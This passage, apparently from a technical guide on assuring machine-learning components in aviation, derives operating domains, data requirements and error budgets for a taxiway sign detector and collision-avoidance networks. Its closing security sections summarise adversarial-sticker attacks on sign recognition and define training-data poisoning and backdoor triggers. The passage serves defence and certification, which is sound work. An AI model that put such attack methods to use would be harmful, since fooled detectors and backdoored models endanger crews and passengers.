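Aviation guidance uses two such lists. EASA defines the operational domain (OD) as the operating conditions for which the whole system is designed, in line with its concept of operations, a document that describes who will use the system and how. The operational design domain (ODD) defines the operating conditions for the learned component and must be more exact. It lists operating parameters, gives a range and a distribution (how often each value occurs) for each, and accounts for dependencies between them. Aircraft makers have always recorded operating conditions, but EASA considers the usual practice too informal for learned components and too coarse for selecting training data.

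The terms are easy to confuse for anyone who also reads car standards, because the car industry uses "ODD" for the conditions in which the whole vehicle's automated system works, which EASA calls the OD.

The table below sketches both domains for the sign detector. The 30-knot limit and the 85 metres come from Pai's example, and the other values are illustrative.

| Parameter | OD (braking system) | ODD (sign detector) | Possible source for the distribution |
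|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing speed | 0 to 30 knots | 0 to 30 knots, but at most 20 when the sun is in the frame | Flight data recorders |
| Light | Day and night | Daylight only | Airline timetables |
| Rain | None to heavy | None to moderate | Airport weather records |
| Distance to the sign | Up to 85 metres | Up to 120 metres | Calculation from speeds and taxi routes |
| Visible part of the sign | "Clearly visible" | At least 80% of its face | Survey of airports |
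| Sun in the frame | Not stated | Yes or no | Sun position and taxi routes |
| Blur from vibration | Not stated | Up to 2 pixels | Tests with the mounted camera |

The last two rows add parameters. A pilot describing the conditions at an airport would not think of camera vibration, but it changes every image the network receives. EASA gives brightness, contrast and vibration blur as examples of such parameters. The ODD is narrower than the OD for light and rain, as is usual, because developers restrict the component to conditions in which it performs well enough. The system must handle the other conditions some other way.

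Occasionally a range is wider, which EASA allows when it improves the model's performance. Here the detector trains on signs up to 120 metres away, so a sign at 85 metres is well within its training range.

The speed limit for a low sun is a dependency between two conditions, which separate ranges for speed and sun could not express. Glare may prevent the detector from recognising a sign until the aircraft is closer. With Pai's figures for reaction time and braking, the crew needs about 40 metres to react and stop at 20 knots, compared with 66 at 30 knots, so at the lower speed the detector can confirm the sign later, when it is larger in the image. The functional requirement would also have to change, because a fixed limit of 66 metres would still require the detector to confirm the sign at the longer distance.

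An error rate estimated from test images applies in service only if conditions occur there about as often as they did in the test. Their distributions are easy to leave out because a table of ranges looks complete without them. For example, aircraft that mostly taxi at 8 knots and aircraft that mostly taxi at 28 knots fit the same range, but the detector may miss far more signs on the faster ones.

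### Deriving a domain for collision avoidance

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) derived ODDs from an OD for a simplified version of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems. Their version has two learned components, which give pilots vertical and horizontal advice.

The operating domain (OD) of the whole system has 37 entries, including altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots, and rates of climb or descent up to 5,000 feet per minute. All adverse weather is outside the OD. The researchers checked whether each entry matters to the component. They dropped latitude and longitude because the right advice is the same everywhere, and terrain because a separate system warns pilots about the ground. They kept the flight rules because these affect how aircraft behave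 and therefore which encounters the data should contain.

They then converted the remaining entries into quantities the component uses. The vertical component needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, so the altitudes themselves can be dropped. The other limits determine the range of this difference. If one aircraft climbs at 5,000 feet per minute while the other descends at the same rate, the difference changes by 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, the longest warning time in the ODD. The range is therefore −10,000 to 10,000 feet. The horizontal component's maximum distance of 122,000 feet appears to come from the same reasoning, since two aircraft flying toward each other, each at 600 knots, together cover about that distance in a minute.

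Lastly, the researchers looked for conditions that the OD had missed by considering the sensors, examining an existing data set and drawing a diagram of everything involved in an encounter. They added the pilot's reaction time from the diagram and GPS position errors from the sensors, and set both to zero, following earlier research for the reaction time. Read literally, a reaction time of zero excludes every human pilot from the ODD, whereas Pai allows three seconds in the braking example. A developer would have to correct this value before using the table for a real aircraft, but because the table lists it, a reviewer can see the assumption and challenge it.

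The DLR researchers compared their result with an ODD for a similar system from MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning in aviation. The MLEAP version has six ranges, while DLR's table for the horizontal component has 18 entries. The additions include the type of aircraft, without which a data team could use helicopter data, and how fast the pilots' own aircraft can turn, which determines whether it can follow the advice.

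The MLEAP version also has no units. It lists speeds of up to 1,200, which DLR's description gives in feet per minute, but that would limit the aircraft to about 12 knots. The speeds are almost certainly in feet per second, which would make the limit about 711 knots. Mistakes like this are easy to make, but a column for units would prevent them.

DLR's table has two gaps. The column for distributions is empty except where a value is constant, because the researchers think that developers can fill it in only after collecting the data. But if developers copy the expected distribution from their data set, the data set will pass any later check against it, however unlike real traffic it is. The expected distribution has to come from another source, such as radar recordings. The second gap is that the format can hold a range for each parameter but not a dependency between parameters, such as "at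 most 20 knots when the sun is in the frame". The researchers acknowledge this and leave it for later versions of the format.

Even with these gaps, the collision-avoidance components are an easy case to monitor. Most of the physical ranges in their ODDs apply to numbers that the components receive as inputs or that ordinary software can calculate from those inputs. A short program can check each number and raise a warning if it is outside its range.

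The sign detector receives only pixels, but its ODD describes the scene they show. The system can't read the amount of rain directly from the pixels, so it must estimate it from the image or obtain it from another sensor. EASA accepts that in computer vision developers will have to define some parameters by meaning, such as "clearly visible", instead of by a measured quantity. A description such as "dry, 15 knots, sign 70 metres ahead, fully visible" also fits a practically unlimited number of images, with different tarmac, buildings, vehicles and shadows. An image can therefore be inside the ODD on every parameter and still be unlike anything in the training data.

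### From the domain to data requirements

Each row of an ODD leads to requirements on the data. The row on vibration means that the images should come from cameras on moving aircraft, or that the data team must add blur that matches measurements from such cameras. The row on visibility sets a threshold for the labelling instructions, so that two people labelling a sign behind a fuel truck apply the same rule. The row on rain requires the team to collect images in moderate rain.

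EASA also asks developers to specify data requirements that don't come from any particular row, namely resolution, protection against corruption, and timeliness. Timeliness means confidence that the data will still apply when the component is in use. If airports are replacing painted signs with illuminated ones, accurate data from ten years ago fails the timeliness requirement.

Keeping the training and test sets independent takes particular care with video. The twelve successive images of one approach are almost identical. If a program assigns images individually at random, some of the twelve will go into the training set and others into the test set. The detector will then do well in the test partly because it was trained on nearly the same images. The requirement should be that all images from one approach, and perhaps all images from one airport, stay in the same set.

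Two reasonable demands on the data are in conflict. EASA wants data sets to be representative, so that their key characteristics have a similar distribution to the conditions of use. Salay and Czarnecki want more examples of the more dangerous inputs, so that the error rate is lowest where errors do the most harm. Suppose the sun is in the frame on one approach in 500. A representative collection of 10,000 approaches would include only about 20 of these, too few for training or for a useful estimate of the error rate.

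Developers can satisfy both demands by including extra low-sun approaches in training, estimating the detector's overall error rate on a representative sample, and then testing it separately on a large set of low-sun approaches. The data requirements should state the purpose of each set, because if the two test sets were later merged, the overall error rate would no longer describe ordinary service.

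There may still be too few real photographs. EASA accepts synthetic images and altered copies of real ones to fill the gaps. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using the invariances from the partial specification, for example by adding snow to existing pictures while keeping their labels. This is easy, but it tests the detector on simulated snow. A network might learn to cope only with the particular white dots that the software draws, so some real images from each condition are still needed to check the artificial ones.

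### Checking coverage

EASA distinguishes completeness, which is whether the data cover the whole ODD, from representativeness. One way to check completeness is to divide every parameter into bands and count the examples in each combination. For the sign detector, three bands each for speed, rain and distance, and two each for sun, blur and visibility, make 216 combinations. The speed limit for low sun rules out 36 of them, leaving 180. Sun showers happen, which is a reason to keep the combinations of moderate rain with the sun in the frame, though an engineer might want to remove them. The team can then collect images for the combinations that have none.

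The method works well with a few parameters but badly with many. Four more parameters with three bands each would raise the number of combinations from 180 to 14,580, and most of them would be rare or empty. The count also depends on where engineers draw the boundaries. A band for distances from 0 to 40 metres could look full even if it contained no sign closer than 30 metres.

To check whether a data set is representative, engineers can run standard statistical tests on any numerical parameter. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, compares two cumulative curves, such as the share of images below each brightness level in the data set and in recordings from service. A large gap between the curves means that the two collections differ. EASA warns that such tests may be too shallow for images. Two collections can match on brightness, speed and time of day even though one contains only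 airports with concrete taxiways, and engineers cannot turn every possible background into a parameter.

Some methods therefore work on the images directly. Principal component analysis compresses each example into two or three numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible, so that engineers can plot the whole data set and look for clusters and empty areas. A two-dimensional plot can hide gaps in the thousands of other dimensions, so it is better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. EASA also describes a general scheme that uses a function to estimate the probability that a data set comes from the intended distribution. The function must return high values for suitable sets and low values for unsuitable ones. It needs no labels, but someone has to supply unsuitable sets to test it on, and they can supply only the kinds they have thought of.

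EASA concludes, partly from the MLEAP project, that developers must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and a great deal of expert judgement. It calls an input a "novelty" if it is inside the ODD by the current parameters but would be outside if the developers had included a parameter that they overlooked. For example, an airport might install No Entry signs made of flickering LEDs. The camera's shutter catches some of them half dark, although the light, distance and visibility are all within range. The engineers would need to add a parameter for the type of lighting, and the signs would be outside the detector's ODD until the engineers had images of such signs and had tested the detector on them.

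## Safety requirements: from a system's failure budget to a model's error rate

No detector will confirm every No Entry sign in time, so developers also need a safety requirement that limits how often it may fail. The illustrative requirement given earlier allowed one missed sign in N and left the safety assessment to set N. In Pai's example, the derivation gives an N of 5,000, then an error rate for the neural network and a size for the test set.

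### The component's share of the budget

Engineers begin a safety assessment by listing the ways each function of the aircraft could fail, called failure conditions, and rating how severe the effects would be. Each severity level has a quantitative safety objective, the highest acceptable average probability of such a failure. For a minor failure condition, Pai uses the limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour from FAA guidance for small aeroplanes. For the most severe failures on large airliners, the usual limit is 1 in a billion.

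Engineers use a fault tree to divide a system's failure budget among its parts. They write the failure condition at the top, put its possible causes below it, and break those down until they reach events they can assign a probability to. If any one cause is enough to produce the failure, they can add the probabilities, which is approximately correct when the probabilities are small. If several causes must occur together, they multiply the probabilities, which is valid only if the causes are independent.

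Pai took most of the figures from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), which assessed the original design. The top event in Pai's revised tree is a malfunction of the alert. It can result from a fault in the cockpit warning system, other hardware failures, or a malfunction of the braking controller. The controller can malfunction because the learned component sent it a wrong answer. No part of this chain has a backup, so a single failure is enough to make the alert malfunction, and the parts' shares of the failure budget must add up to no more than the total.

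Dmitriev and colleagues gave the learned component a limit of 4 in 10,000 per flight for missing a sign. They assumed a four-hour flight with two No Entry signs, so they halved the figure to 2 in 10,000. If the hourly limit is spread over four hours, the alert as a whole may malfunction on 4 flights in 1,000, and the component's share of that is about a tenth. Pai states the result "per taxi operation", but the halving makes sense only if the halved limit applies to each sign, and the calculation that follows also treats signs one at a time.

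Pai also corrects the earlier tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. An alert can fail to appear even when all the equipment is working, because the network did not recognise the sign. Without a separate entry for this event, the tree would omit the most important failure for a learned component.

The minor rating relies on the pilots' own lookout as a backup, but a low sun can dazzle the pilots and the camera at the same time, so that both protections fail together. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024) addresses a similar problem, advising developers who duplicate a function to make it more reliable to check that the two versions' errors are uncorrelated.

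### Why a probability for a model breaks with practice

EASA explains that conventional assessments treat only hardware failures as random. A pump wears out unpredictably, whereas a software bug causes a failure every time the inputs reach it. The recommended practice for fault trees therefore includes only hardware failures. Pai follows this practice by leaving out failures of the ordinary software in the controller and the warning system, but adds an entry for wrong answers from the learned component.

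Pai's justification is that the chance comes from the inputs, since nobody knows which images will arrive. The network's failure probability is the total probability of all the images that it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ 1<sub>f</sub>(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that image x occurs in service, and 1<sub>f</sub>(x) is 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose the network fails on every image with the sun in the frame and on no others, and such images make up 1% of those it receives. Its failure probability is then 1%, even though the network is deterministic. If every wrong answer counts equally, a safety engineer's failure probability is the same quantity as the generalisation error that data scientists use to measure performance.

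The argument also applies to ordinary software, because nothing in the formula is specific to learning. A program that crashes on certain inputs has a failure probability in the same sense. In practice, though, developers of ordinary software expect to fix the mistakes they find, and the failures that remain are usually too rare to count. When developers finish an image network, they expect it to keep making errors often enough to measure. It would be odd to leave a known error rate of several per cent out of the safety assessment just because the network is software.

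EASA accepts the approach with reservations. When a project needs a quantitative assessment, the performance figures should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each kind of failure. EASA adds in a footnote that connecting probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation. The question is also open in the United States. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA final report on a project that ran until 2024, recommends new AI-specific standards and better methods for managing the uncertainty in models.

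### From twelve images to one error rate

The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 successive images, in any order, so 7 misses are a failure. Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in any one image. If the misses are independent of each other, the probability that the component misses the sign altogether follows the binomial formula:

P(at least 7 misses) = Σ C(12, i) · p<sup>i</sup> · (1 − p)<sup>12−i</sup>, for i from 7 to 12

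C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. With p = 0.1, the term for exactly 7 misses is 792 × 0.1<sup>7</sup> × 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 4.7 in 100,000. The terms for 8 to 12 misses bring the total to 5.0 in 100,000. So if the network misses the sign in one image out of ten, the component misses about one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the budget. The component's miss rate rises quickly with p and reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 at p = 0.124.

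Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution instead, and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of 5 detections. Pai considers the justification for this weak. The binomial formula gives about 4 in 10,000 for that combination, twice the limit.

Pai sets the required miss rate at 0.1 and keeps the distance to 0.124 as a margin. The main requirements then form a chain:

| Level | Requirement | Source of the number |
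|---|---|---|
| Alert function | Malfunctions at most once in 1,000 flight hours | Minor severity |
| Learned component | Misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 | Fault tree |
| Postprocessing | Confirms a sign on at least 6 detections out of 12 | Choice of threshold |
| Network in service | Generalisation error of at most 0.124 | Binomial formula at the limit |
| Network in testing | Misses at most 10% of signs, a recall of at least 0.9 | Binomial formula with a margin |

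Recall is the share of images containing a sign in which the network detects it. The requirement on generalisation error also needs to be restricted to images that contain a sign. Pai states this restriction in the surrounding text but not in the requirement itself. Most images from a taxiing aircraft show no sign. If signs appear in fewer than 12% of them, a network that never reports a sign has an overall error below 0.124 and would meet the requirement.

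Another of Pai's requirements is hard to apply as worded. It limits the share of misses in each set of 12 images to 0.187, which is one standard deviation above the average for a network with p = 0.1. Three misses exceed this limit, and a network that exactly meets the main requirement would have three or more on about one approach in nine. The component would still confirm nearly all of the signs on those approaches. The limit would be a reasonable early warning, but it cannot serve as a pass mark for every approach.

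### The size of the test

An estimate of the generalisation error from a test set could be too favourable by chance. Pai limits this risk with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded quantity whatever its distribution. For n independent samples, the probability that the measured error differs from the true one by more than a tolerance ε is at most

δ = 2e<sup>−2nε²</sup>, which requires n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

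The measured miss rate may be up to 0.1 and the true miss rate up to 0.124, a difference of 0.024. Pai halves this difference for safety, so ε is 0.012, and sets δ at 0.001. The formula then gives a test size of n = 26,393. If a network misses 10% of the signs in a test of this size, its true miss rate is almost certainly below 0.112.

The inequality gives a pessimistic number of samples because it uses no information about the distribution. Pai mentions that developers could approximate the binomial distribution with a normal one, which lowers the number to about 7,000 at the same tolerance and confidence. The tolerance matters more than the method, since halving the tolerance quadruples the number of samples.

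Pai suggests that developers could size the training set in the same way, which is doubtful. The inequality in this form applies to a network that developers fixed before seeing the sample, whereas training fits the network to its sample. Bounds for training data must account for every function the algorithm could have chosen. EASA gives one such bound based on the VC dimension, a measure of how complex a family of functions is. For a family with a VC dimension of one million, a tolerance of 0.012 would require more than 80 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and accepts a large separate test set instead.

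The 26,393 samples must be independent of each other, so the twelve images from one approach do not count as twelve samples. A developer would therefore need one image from each of 26,393 approaches, or about 13,000 flights with two signs each.

### Why neighbouring images fail together

The binomial formula also requires independence, and here the problem is more serious. Pai concedes that successive video images, and therefore the network's answers to them, are correlated, and that the condition for using the formula "is not met".

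Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe two kinds of error in a series of images. Some errors are isolated. The network gets one image wrong because of an accidental combination of pixels, and changing a single pixel might correct it. The next image is slightly different, so the network is no more likely than usual to fail on it. Other errors occur because the aircraft is in conditions that make the task harder or for which the network had little training data. Those conditions last longer than a tenth of a second, so if the network misses the sign in one image, it will probably miss it in the next.

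The formula holds only if errors on different images of the same sign are independent. Suppose a network misses every image on one in ten approaches to a sign and none on the others. Its miss rate per image is 0.1, so its recall is exactly the required 0.9, but the component misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

A milder and more plausible case also exceeds the failure budget. Suppose the sun is in the frame on one approach in 500, and the network misses the sign in 60% of images on those approaches, compared with 5% on all others. Its overall miss rate is 5.1%, about half of what the requirement allows. But the component fails to confirm two out of three signs in low sun, so over all approaches it misses about 13 signs in 10,000, more than six times the limit.

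Pai defends the method as a way to write requirements, not to verify them. Developers must test the finished component on real, correlated sequences of images against all the requirements, including the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000. Pai also argues that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is consistently wrong, so the requirements should be adequate for any network that meets them.

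The first part of this defence is sound, because testing the component against the limit on missed signs will expose both of the networks described above if the test includes enough approaches. The second part is unsound, because both networks meet the per-image requirement but exceed the per-sign limit. The miss rate of 0.1 is a sensible training target, but meeting it is not evidence that the component is safe.

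Engineers can test the limit directly on whole approaches. If a component gets through about 15,000 independent approaches without missing a sign, they can be 95% confident that it meets the limit of 2 in 10,000. Pai's sample already calls for 26,393 independent approaches, so a developer who keeps all 12 images from each, instead of one, can run this test without collecting more approaches and without assuming that misses on those images are independent.

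This approach works only because the failure is minor. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, study a hypothetical system at the highest assurance level, in which networks use three cameras to align an aircraft with the centre of the runway after landing. Nobody could collect enough landings to test directly for a rate of 1 failure in a billion. The binomial formula could still give a rate that low without any improvement in the network. If the braking system confirmed a sign on only 2 detections out of 12, a network with a miss rate of 0.1 would, according to the formula, miss about 1 sign in 9 billion. But the formula assumes that misses are independent, and one smear on the lens could hide the sign in all 12 images. Paul and colleagues conclude that analysing a model in isolation is not sufficient,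 and they use a structured argument to connect its accuracy, robustness and data to the hazards of the whole system.

One step in EASA's guidance addresses correlated errors more directly. The guidance outlines nine steps from defining a component's inputs and outputs to setting its safety requirements, and much of this resembles Pai's derivation. But the steps also include finding the parts of the ODD where errors are unusually frequent, and dealing with them by changing the system or limiting its use. Cima and colleagues also recommend calculating average errors for separate parts of the domain, since an overall average can hide a part where errors are high. For the sign detector, this would show the 60% miss rate in low sun before anyone multiplied probabilities.

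### Conditions of use and similar signs

Pai's numbers also depend on how often each condition occurs in service. In the low-sun example, suppose an airline moves its aircraft to an airport where the taxiways face the morning sun, and one approach in 50 now has the sun in the frame. The component then misses about 13 signs in 1,000 instead of 13 in 10,000, even though the network is the same and every image is still within its ODD. Pai says developers must therefore describe the distribution carefully as part of the ODD and state how long they expect it to remain stable. The budget gives no protection against conditions that are missing from the test data, which is one reason to require the component to detect them.

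The analysis also assumes that the scene contains no other object that the network could mistake for a No Entry sign. This is a strong assumption at an airport, where the signs at runway entrances have white lettering on a red background. It does not distort the calculation of missed signs, because a second red sign does not make the first one harder to see, but it excludes the most likely cause of unneeded alerts.

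Pai's remaining assumptions are that the camera works, is calibrated and is firmly mounted, that no data are lost or out of order, and that preprocessing adds nothing misleading to the images. A fault tree can cover a broken camera as an ordinary hardware failure. A camera that still works but has moved by two degrees is harder to classify, because the hardware has not failed but the network is receiving images it was not trained for.

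### Performance and robustness

Engineers in other industries often have no official table that converts severity into a probability. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) offers a method that does not need one. Its six stages produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers can base the acceptable risk on an existing system, on standards, or on the judgement of experts and users. For a component that looks for cancer in X-ray images, for example, they would consider how well human experts do the same task and whether a clinician checks each result.

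In Stage 1, engineers assign system safety requirements to the learned component and state them without mentioning machine learning. One example requires the component to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres from it. Hawkins and colleagues want this step to account for any backup from ordinary software or a person, and for the human tendency to trust automation too much.

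Stage 2 turns these into requirements on the model, which must cover both performance and robustness. Performance requirements are measurable. For example, the model shall place a feature within 5 pixels of its true position, or detect a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness requirements cover variation in the inputs. For example, the model shall perform as required throughout a defined range of lighting, and shall identify people whatever their pose. Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and check whether it behaves safely.

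Stage 2 also covers which errors matter. If a car reads a 40 mph sign as 30, it drives too slowly, but if it reads the sign as 70, someone may die. An accuracy figure counts each as one error. The accuracy of 0.93 has the same weakness as Pai's limit on generalisation error, because a model that never reports anyone would pass if people appeared in fewer than 7% of the images. Hawkins and colleagues do not derive the figure from an acceptable risk either. AMLAS requires a developer to have such a figure and relate it to a hazard, and Pai shows one way to calculate it.

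The meaning of "robustness" varies, so two suppliers could both state that a detector is robust after testing different things. Hawkins and colleagues use the word for inputs that differ from the training data, for example because of a flooded road or a failing sensor, but are still similar to them. EASA has a stability objective for small fluctuations such as sensor noise, and a separate robustness objective that covers out-of-distribution inputs, inputs that testers design to provoke errors, and adverse conditions such as snow and fog.

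Pai would prefer not to separate robustness from generalisation. Engineers treat a lack of robustness in conventional software as a sign of inadequate requirements, and Pai argues that a network that fails on unusual inputs likewise has a poorly defined ODD. Pai would include abnormal inputs and their probabilities in the ODD, and divide the permitted generalisation error of 0.124 between failures on normal and abnormal inputs. Pai has not yet worked out how to set the shares.

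Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, reach a similar conclusion starting from AMLAS. They propose writing each safety requirement as a performance requirement with a named set of operating conditions. The requirement for the crossing is then that the component identify pedestrians in their correct position "under all conditions defined in" a particular row of a table. One row might describe an undamaged camera and another a slightly scratched lens. Together, the rows should cover all the system's operating conditions.

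To build the tables, engineers start from a published list of 30 factors that degrade a car's camera. They keep those that change the image, such as misalignment, ageing electronics, dirt, extreme temperature and distortion by the windscreen. They give each factor two or three states and remove combinations that cannot occur. The proposal has five tables, one for each type of factor. Each table has between 12 and 108 rows, for a total of 252.

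A requirement written this way would expose the weak network from the low-sun example. The network fails a requirement for recall of at least 0.9 "with the sun in the frame", whereas an average over all approaches hides the problem. However, applying Pai's sample size to each of 252 rows would require about 6.7 million independent test images. Separate tables also miss combinations across types, such as a scratched lens in poor light, but a single table for everything would have about 80 million rows. Shahbeigi and colleagues present the proposal as a position paper, without an experiment, and leave the question of which rows matter most to later work.

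An engineer can use the failure budget to choose an error rate for each condition. A rare condition can have a higher error rate because it contributes less to the total. If the sign detector misses 10% of images on ordinary approaches, those approaches use 5 in 100,000 of the budget and leave 15 in 100,000 for approaches in low sun. One approach in 500 is in low sun, so the component could miss 7.5% of the signs on those approaches and stay within its limit. By the binomial formula, the network could then miss about a third of the images in low sun, but not 60%. The engineer might still want a stricter figure, since the pilots are also dazzled. The calculation shows where a recall of 0.9 is necessary and where a lower one is enough, and it gives each named condition a figure that can be traced to the fault tree.

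### Unneeded alerts

All the requirements in Pai's chain limit missed signs. A network that detects every No Entry sign but also reports one wherever there is red paint would meet them all. However, the failure condition at the top of the fault tree includes alerts with no restricted area nearby, and these false alerts must count against the same failure budget. Pai leaves them to future work and admits that without them the requirements are "more optimistic than they should be".

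Lowering the threshold of 6 detections reduces missed signs but increases unneeded alerts, which have far more opportunities to occur. The component has only one set of 12 images in which to detect each sign, but it processes about 750 sets during 15 minutes of taxiing. Nearly all of those sets contain no sign, and each one that doesn't could trigger an unneeded alert.

The table below uses the binomial formula for both errors. It assumes, for illustration, that the network wrongly detects a sign in 5% of the images without one, and that these mistakes are independent.

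| Detections required out of 12 | Highest permitted miss rate per image | Taxi operations with an unneeded alert |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | About 1 in 7 |
| 6 | 0.12 | About 1 in 120 |
| 7 | 0.08 | About 1 in 2,700 |

With Pai's threshold of 6, unneeded alerts would be roughly 40 times as frequent as the limit for missed signs. To reduce them to 2 in 10,000 taxi operations, the network must make mistaken detections in at most about 2.6% of empty images. With a threshold of 7, unneeded alerts nearly meet the limit, but the network must then miss fewer than one in twelve sign images, so the required miss rate of 0.1 is too high. Red objects that stay in view would make the real figures worse because they can cause a series of mistaken detections, just as a low sun causes a series of misses.

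Splitting the failure budget also increases the number of test samples needed. If missed signs and unneeded alerts each received half of the 2 in 10,000, the highest permitted miss rate would fall from 0.124 to about 0.111. A network with a measured miss rate of 0.1 would still comply, but its margin would shrink by more than half, and the test would need over 120,000 independent samples with Pai's method instead of 26,393.

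Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, since a system can look safe by that measure and still be unfit for use. If crews learn to ignore the alert because of false alarms, a low rate of missed signs does not protect anyone. The requirement should therefore state both error rates and the threshold at which they apply.

Developers can relax both limits at once only with a better network or with more evidence about each sign. Pai mentions longer sequences of images as a possible extension. If the detector began at 120 metres instead of 85, it would have about 35 images at top speed instead of 12. The formula would then permit more errors of both kinds in each image. The real gain would be smaller, because a sign is harder to recognise at 120 metres and a dirty lens would affect all 35 images.

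## Security requirements

Unlike the sign detector's failure budget, which covers chance errors, a security requirement covers deliberate harm. It assumes that an attacker will look for the component's worst case and exploit it.

A missed sign can fall under different requirements, depending on why the detector missed it. If the detector misses a clean sign on a clear day, the miss counts against the safety requirement on error rates. If mud hides part of the sign, the developer needs a robustness requirement for natural disturbances. If someone tests many stickers on a copy of the detector and puts the most effective one on a real sign, the miss is a security problem. Mud could in principle form the same pattern, but this is too unlikely for developers to plan for.

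### Why an average failure rate does not cover chosen inputs

Pai's failure probability is the total probability of all the images that the network gets wrong. An attacker makes those probabilities irrelevant. If A is the set of images that the attacker can bring about, the result depends on

max 1<sub>f</sub>(x), for x in A

This equals 1 if A contains any image on which the network fails. A network that fails on one image in a million in ordinary use may still fail every time someone attacks it.

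The confirmation step gives little protection either, because a sticker on the sign appears in all twelve images.

A security requirement must therefore state what the attacker knows and can do (the threat model) and what the component must still achieve, rather than set a limit of one failure in N. In one threat model for the sign detector, the attacker can put stickers on signs and owns a copy of the component, but cannot change any file on the aircraft.

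### Tests with altered road signs

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether stickers that fool research models also fool cars on the market. They used four car models from 2023 or 2024, stop signs and 25 mph signs, and three published methods of designing stickers. Because manufacturers keep their networks secret, the researchers designed the stickers on two public networks and hoped they would also work on the cars. They tested each of the 30 resulting combinations in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

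The cars read every unaltered sign. In 28 of the 30 combinations the stickers had no effect, and in the other two they hid the sign on all three runs. The stickers' overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for stickers tested on networks other than the ones used to design them.

The low average is only partly reassuring. Both successes were against stop signs on the same car model, and two of the six stop-sign stickers worked on it every time. An attacker who rented that car and tried all six would soon know which to use. Three runs are also too few to show that a sticker doesn't work, because one that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing all three.

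Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the gap. Three of the four car models kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, and still had it in memory a minute after the researchers hid it. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while a fake sign needs to work only once. If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five independent moments, it hides a sign on about 3% of approaches but creates a false one on about 97%. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every sticker and the car that the stickers fooled had it.

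The braking system's alert works similarly, because once the component has confirmed a sign, later misses do not cancel the alert. The developer should therefore give false signs at least as much attention as hidden ones. The results also favour testing the whole component against altered signs, since testing the network alone would leave out the effect of memory.

Defences have improved, but the evidence for them is often thin. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a training method intended to make sign classifiers harder to fool. The researchers photographed an altered speed-limit sign from four distances and tested four types of network on the photographs. The ordinary versions of the networks were right in 6 of 16 cases and the hardened versions in 12. All 16 cases come from one sign, and the researchers left tests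 against attackers with direct access to the deployed network for future work. A developer who based a requirement on this result would need to test against such attackers, because they will find the worst case.

### What to protect, from training data to records

An attacker can also interfere with the component long before the aircraft taxis, or afterwards through its updates and records. The requirements below are examples. Several use a hash, which is a short value calculated from a file. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash.

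| What to protect | Property required | Requirement for the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | Integrity and known origin | Before each training or test run, a program shall compare every image's hash with the register made at collection, and stop the run if any differs. |
| Labels and outside suppliers | Independent checking | Two people from different companies shall label each image without seeing each other's answers, and a third shall settle disagreements. |
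| Model file | Integrity | Before each flight, the component shall calculate the hash of its model and settings, and report itself unavailable if the hash differs from the approved value. |
| Input channel | Authenticity and freshness | The component shall reject video that lacks the camera's digital signature or is more than 0.2 seconds old. |
| Update channel | Authenticity and correct order | The component shall install only signed updates with a higher version number than the installed one. |
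| Recorded data | Integrity and confidentiality | The storage unit shall reveal any change to a record or deletion of one, and open records only to authorised staff. |

Engineers can verify most of these requirements by breaking them on purpose, for example by changing one pixel in a training image or feeding old video into the camera's cable.

The integrity check has to cover the settings as well as the model. If somebody raised the confirmation threshold from 6 detections out of 12 to all 12, a network that misses one image in ten would leave 72% of signs unconfirmed, even though every weight in the model was still correct.

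The rule on version numbers is needed because a signature shows who approved a file but not whether the file is current. Without the rule, an attacker could install an old model that has a valid signature but a known weakness. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, treats upgrades as a separate stage of the life cycle, with their own integrity and availability challenges.

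A signature on the video proves that the images came from the camera, but nothing can authenticate the scene in front of it. Somebody could put up a genuine No Entry sign where none belongs, and the detector would correctly report it. Comparing detections with the airport map would reveal the extra sign. For altered signs, the developer could require the component to confirm the sign on a stated share of test approaches. The testers would have full access to the model and could alter up to a stated part of the sign's face. A pass would show only that these testers found no way to push the component below the required share in the time they had.

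### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what the model learns. In one form, the attacker adds examples that teach the model to misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger and to act normally otherwise. Security researchers call the result a backdoor.

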